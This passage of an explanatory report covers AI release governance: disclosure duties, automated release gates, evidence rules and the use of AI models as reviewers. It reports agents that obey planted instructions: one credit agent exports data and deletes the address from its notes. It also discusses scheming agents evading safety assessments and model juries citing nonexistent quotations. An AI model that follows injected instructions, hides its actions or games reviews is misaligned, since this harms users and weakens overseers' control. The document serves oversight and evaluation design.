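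As enacted in 2025, the Act's fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer has to disclose:

- a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and how it reviews risks before deployment
- a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
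- critical safety incidents, which it must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury
- summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, which it must send to the same office, normally every three months

The duty to report on internal use matters for automated research because a model can speed up a company's work months before its release, or even if it is never released. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

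The Act therefore formalises part of the record. It requires summaries of the claim and the evidence, but developers do not have to publish dissent, name the person who approved a release or say what would reverse the decision. It also sets no acceptable level of risk. Checking the disclosures requires people who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, and the Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to do this.

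## Automating the steps: release rules in code and AI models as judges

Skilled reviewers are scarce, and many AI systems change too often for people to check every version. Developers can give part of the work to a gate, a program that tests each new version against a release rule. A gate needs evidence in a fixed format, conditions to check, and an outcome for each condition, which is usually pass, review or block.

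Suppose the office agent's team sets its tolerance, the highest leak rate it will accept, at 0.5%. That is the break-even rate when a leak costs $200. The gate checks the conditions in this list in order and stops at the first one that holds.

| Condition | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A record is missing, or the tested version is not the one up for release | Review | Somebody changed the agent's instructions after the test |
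| The lowest leak rate compatible with the data is above 0.5% | Block | Ten or more confirmed leaks in 1,200 runs |
| The highest leak rate compatible with the data is above 0.5% | Review | Two leaks in 1,200 runs (upper bound 0.58%) |
| None of the above | Pass | No confirmed leaks in 1,000 runs (upper bound 0.33%) |

Two leaks lead to a review because they don't show whether the rate is too high. The last two examples come from the same test, with and without the runs the team excluded. The gate gives the same outcome for the same file, but whoever decides which runs go into the file also decides between pass and review.

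### Which evidence can block a release

*EIO-Agents* is an open specification, with software, that sets out which kinds of evidence can lead to which outcome. It has five stages.

| Stage | What it contains | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Everything recorded during a run | Incoming requests, the agent's messages, its tool calls |
| Evidence | An item labelled with its type, source and exact location | The mail program's receipt for a message the agent sent |
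| Claim | A statement that a named behaviour passed or failed | The agent sent a record file to an outside address |
| Proof | A status of "proven" or "unproven", set by rule | Proven, because code matched the file and the address |
| Decision | Pass, review or block | Block |

The labels prevent the common mistake of treating an attack on the agent as proof that it obeyed. An email telling the agent to send out a record shows only that somebody attacked it. Only evidence such as the agent's own words, its tool calls or a change in the system's state can show what it did.

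A claim is proven if code or an identified person decided it, it cites the exact location of evidence of what the agent did, and it records either the named behaviour itself or a narrower sign of it that recurred in every retest. Only a proven failure or a use that the deployer has prohibited blocks a release. Other serious problems lead to review.

An AI model's interpretation of a text can therefore send a release to review but can never block it, even if every model on a jury agrees. The worked cases in *EIO-Agents* suggest why this is sensible. In a test of an agent that assesses credit applications, a jury of models made 184 decisions, and 43 of them were based only on quotations that appear nowhere in the relevant part of the record.

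The credit agent was blocked because of one finding out of 12. A message posing as a system notice told it to export data to an outside address and then delete the address from its notes. The agent complied, and did so again in all five retests. An agent that grades exams also obeyed a planted instruction and got the same overall score, but it didn't repeat the behaviour in five retests, so its outcome was review.

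Under these rules, real failures can fail to stop a release. An agent that repeats a failure half the time has only a 3% chance of repeating it in all five retests, so an intermittent failure will often stay unproven if the test recorded only a narrower sign of it. Recognising some other failures, such as an invented medical fact, requires reading for meaning. In a test of a healthcare agent, only the jury reported failures in behaviour, so the outcome was review despite 30 jury findings. A deployer who wants such failures to stop a release can have a person confirm them.

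The software also detects tampering. Changing the credit agent's outcome by hand from block to pass caused three separate checks to fail. But a valid record doesn't show that the test took place or that a proven claim is true. The specification's author works for the company that created it.

### Keeping authorisation separate

A gate's outcome is only a recommendation until someone acts on it. Srivastava's R-BED uses an invented agent that issues refunds to show how the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the authorisation can diverge.

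None of 25 forced attempts produced a refund above the limit, which gives an upper bound of 13.7% on the rate of such refunds. This exceeded the 10% tolerance fixed before the test, so the evidence assessment was "unresolved", a status R-BED never treats as safe. The developer then added a check on the server, and an independent reviewer saw no such refund in 60 attempts. The bound fell to 6.0%, and the claim became "supported".

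The authoriser still could not approve a full release, because there was no evidence from realistic use for a separate claim that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund. R-BED allowed only a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days, with a named authoriser and a list of events that would end the pilot.

Evidence also lapses when the system changes. In the example, a small edit to the instructions has no effect, but a major change of model makes the refund claim unresolved again. R-BED has no rule for small edits that add up to a large one, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

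Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses about R-BED. Three of them are that reviewers would agree on a claim's status, that teams could keep the records at an acceptable cost, and that the rules would block releases experts consider unsupported without blocking many they consider justified. The public software package covers only part of the method and omits the rules for lapsing evidence.

### Combining results automatically

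When a system has several parts, the gate also needs rules for combining their results. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "composition calculus", a set of such rules that a developer's build software can apply. Each test result becomes a record containing the property, its value, the measurement method and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested.

The case study is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and somebody adds 2,000 rated 80%. The software updates the rating to the weighted average, 92%, without a new test. Another rule makes one result depend on another, so a score for the chatbot's search model counts only if the model's training finished properly. A third rule gives a group of models that vote together the lowest robustness score of any member.

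The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but each rule contains an assumption. If half of all questions concern the new documents, the material behind the answers is 87.5% accurate, not 92%. Taking the lowest score, which Zhao calls conservative, can overstate safety. Suppose one model withstands 80% of attacks and another 60%, and the pair is safe only when both withstand the attack. If they never fail on the same attack, the pair withstands 40%, not the 60% given by the rule.

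Zhao's sample gate requires certified data, a search score above 0.90 and a jailbreak-resistance score above 0.95. The gate never blocks a release in the paper's case study, although Zhao presents the study in the summary as a demonstration of blocking non-compliant deployments. The chatbot is already in use when its error rate rises from 2% to 5%. A rate above 3% alerts the engineers, and a rate above 4% restores the previous version. This is useful, but users have already received wrong answers by then.

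Zhao would have the gate require an expert's signed review of qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a system shares human values.

### A bound of 13.9% and a tolerance of 20%

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a person's choice deciding an automated verdict. Zhu and Chang tested how often a fault-finding program would report a fault in a healthy component of a simulated 24-component system. It did so for none of the 20 components that had enough data, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 13.9% on that rate. They had set the tolerance at 20% before the test, so the result was "SAFETY CONFIRMED".

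The refund agent had slightly stronger evidence, with 25 clean trials and a bound of 13.7%, but its claim stayed unresolved because its tolerance was 10%. At that tolerance, Zhu and Chang would have needed at least 29 healthy components, more than their simulator contained. The code compared the bound with a tolerance that people had chosen. Zhu and Chang say their 20% tolerance is not a universal standard and warn that somebody may copy it into another field without checking that it fits.

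The three verbs in the title describe how the protocol avoids unsupported verdicts. The program **refuses** to score a component when it has too little data. Each component ran under three levels of demand, and the program scored only 54 of the 72 combinations. The office agent's gate needs a similar rule, or the agent could pass the gate without ever being tested on shared links. Refusals can also hide problems, since they may cluster on rarely used parts of a system that matter to a few users.

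**Decomposing** means reporting separately whether the test ran properly, how much it covered, whether the safety bound met the tolerance, and whether each hypothesis held. A good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

To **refresh** is to respond to changed conditions by collecting new reference data. On fault-free data, a monitor for such changes raised an alarm in 29 of 45 batches (64%). Its reference data came from the middle level of demand, and all 29 alarms occurred at other levels, so the monitor had correctly detected different demand. A gate that treated these alarms as faults would have blocked a healthy system. Zhu and Chang did not test whether new reference data would prevent this.

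### Can an AI model do the review?

All these gates leave the hard cases to a reviewer, which could be another AI model. Release decisions have no answer key, so it is hard to test whether a model makes them well. The closest evidence concerns a related kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

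Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing.

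Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The human figure of 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and a human reviewer working alone may not be reliable either. The answer key also records which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have produced better research. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

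Some of the models' errors would matter in a release review. Swapping the positions of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite a rubric in their instructions against doing so. A model reviewing a safety case might similarly reward it for answering every heading on the form. Encouragingly, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort.

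### The case for automation, and its limits

Software is fast, consistent and able to cover far more material than people can. Zhao expects a gate to check a large project's records in seconds, and to recheck only the parts affected by a change. Code applies the same rule to every release. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have read.

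AI models can also do good safety work when the result is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

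*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the final safety judgement is a different kind of task. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming.

Two parts of that assessment have no clear check. One is deciding how much indirect measures, such as honesty tests, reveal about dangerous behaviour that nobody can safely provoke. The other is combining results whose errors may be linked. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong whenever it is false,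 that chance is at least 5%.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and agents can produce more research than people have time to check. These problems can arise even if the agents are not working against their developers.

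This is an untested argument about future systems, and its strength depends on how quickly mistakes are discovered. In most fields, later results expose earlier errors, but a wrong verdict on a very capable scheming agent might be discovered only after a catastrophe. The office agent is a much easier case because its team can run a small pilot and count the leaks. An AI reviewer is easier to justify when its mistakes will show up quickly and do little damage.

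### Signs of a bad gate

One warning sign is that a team changes a threshold after seeing the results. If the office agent's upper bound is 0.58% and the team then raises its tolerance from 0.5% to 0.6%, the gate will pass the agent even though the evidence is the same. The team may have a good reason for the new figure, but a reader can judge it only if the gate's history shows who changed what and when. Under R-BED, every exception to a rule needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and granting an exception doesn't change the status of the evidence.

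Another sign is a gate score that improves while other measures do not. If the gate counts only attached record files, developers will fix attachments first, and the agent may still type customers' details into its messages. The team can check for this by having people read a random sample of transcripts and keeping their findings out of the agent's training.

A convenient measure can also be the wrong one from the start. Zhu and Chang planted faults by altering parts of a component. The share of normal activity that passed through the altered part was a better predictor of whether the program would detect the fault than the share of the component they had altered. For the office agent, fixing 90 of 100 templates may achieve little if the other ten account for half of the real work.

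Reviews that always pass are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who has approved 200 releases in a row may have seen only good releases or may have stopped reading them. Srivastava would give human oversight credit only if it has been tested with planted errors at a realistic workload and the reviewer has the power to stop the action. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of bad cases has only about a 3% chance of missing five or more out of ten planted ones, so missing that many would be good evidence that the reviews are not working.

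The team can test the whole gate in the same way. The *EIO-Agents* software plants 31 errors in a valid record and has to catch every one, but this tests only the record-keeping. The office agent's team could submit an old version that it knows to be leaking and not tell the reviewer. If that version is approved, the team should find out why before relying on the gate again.
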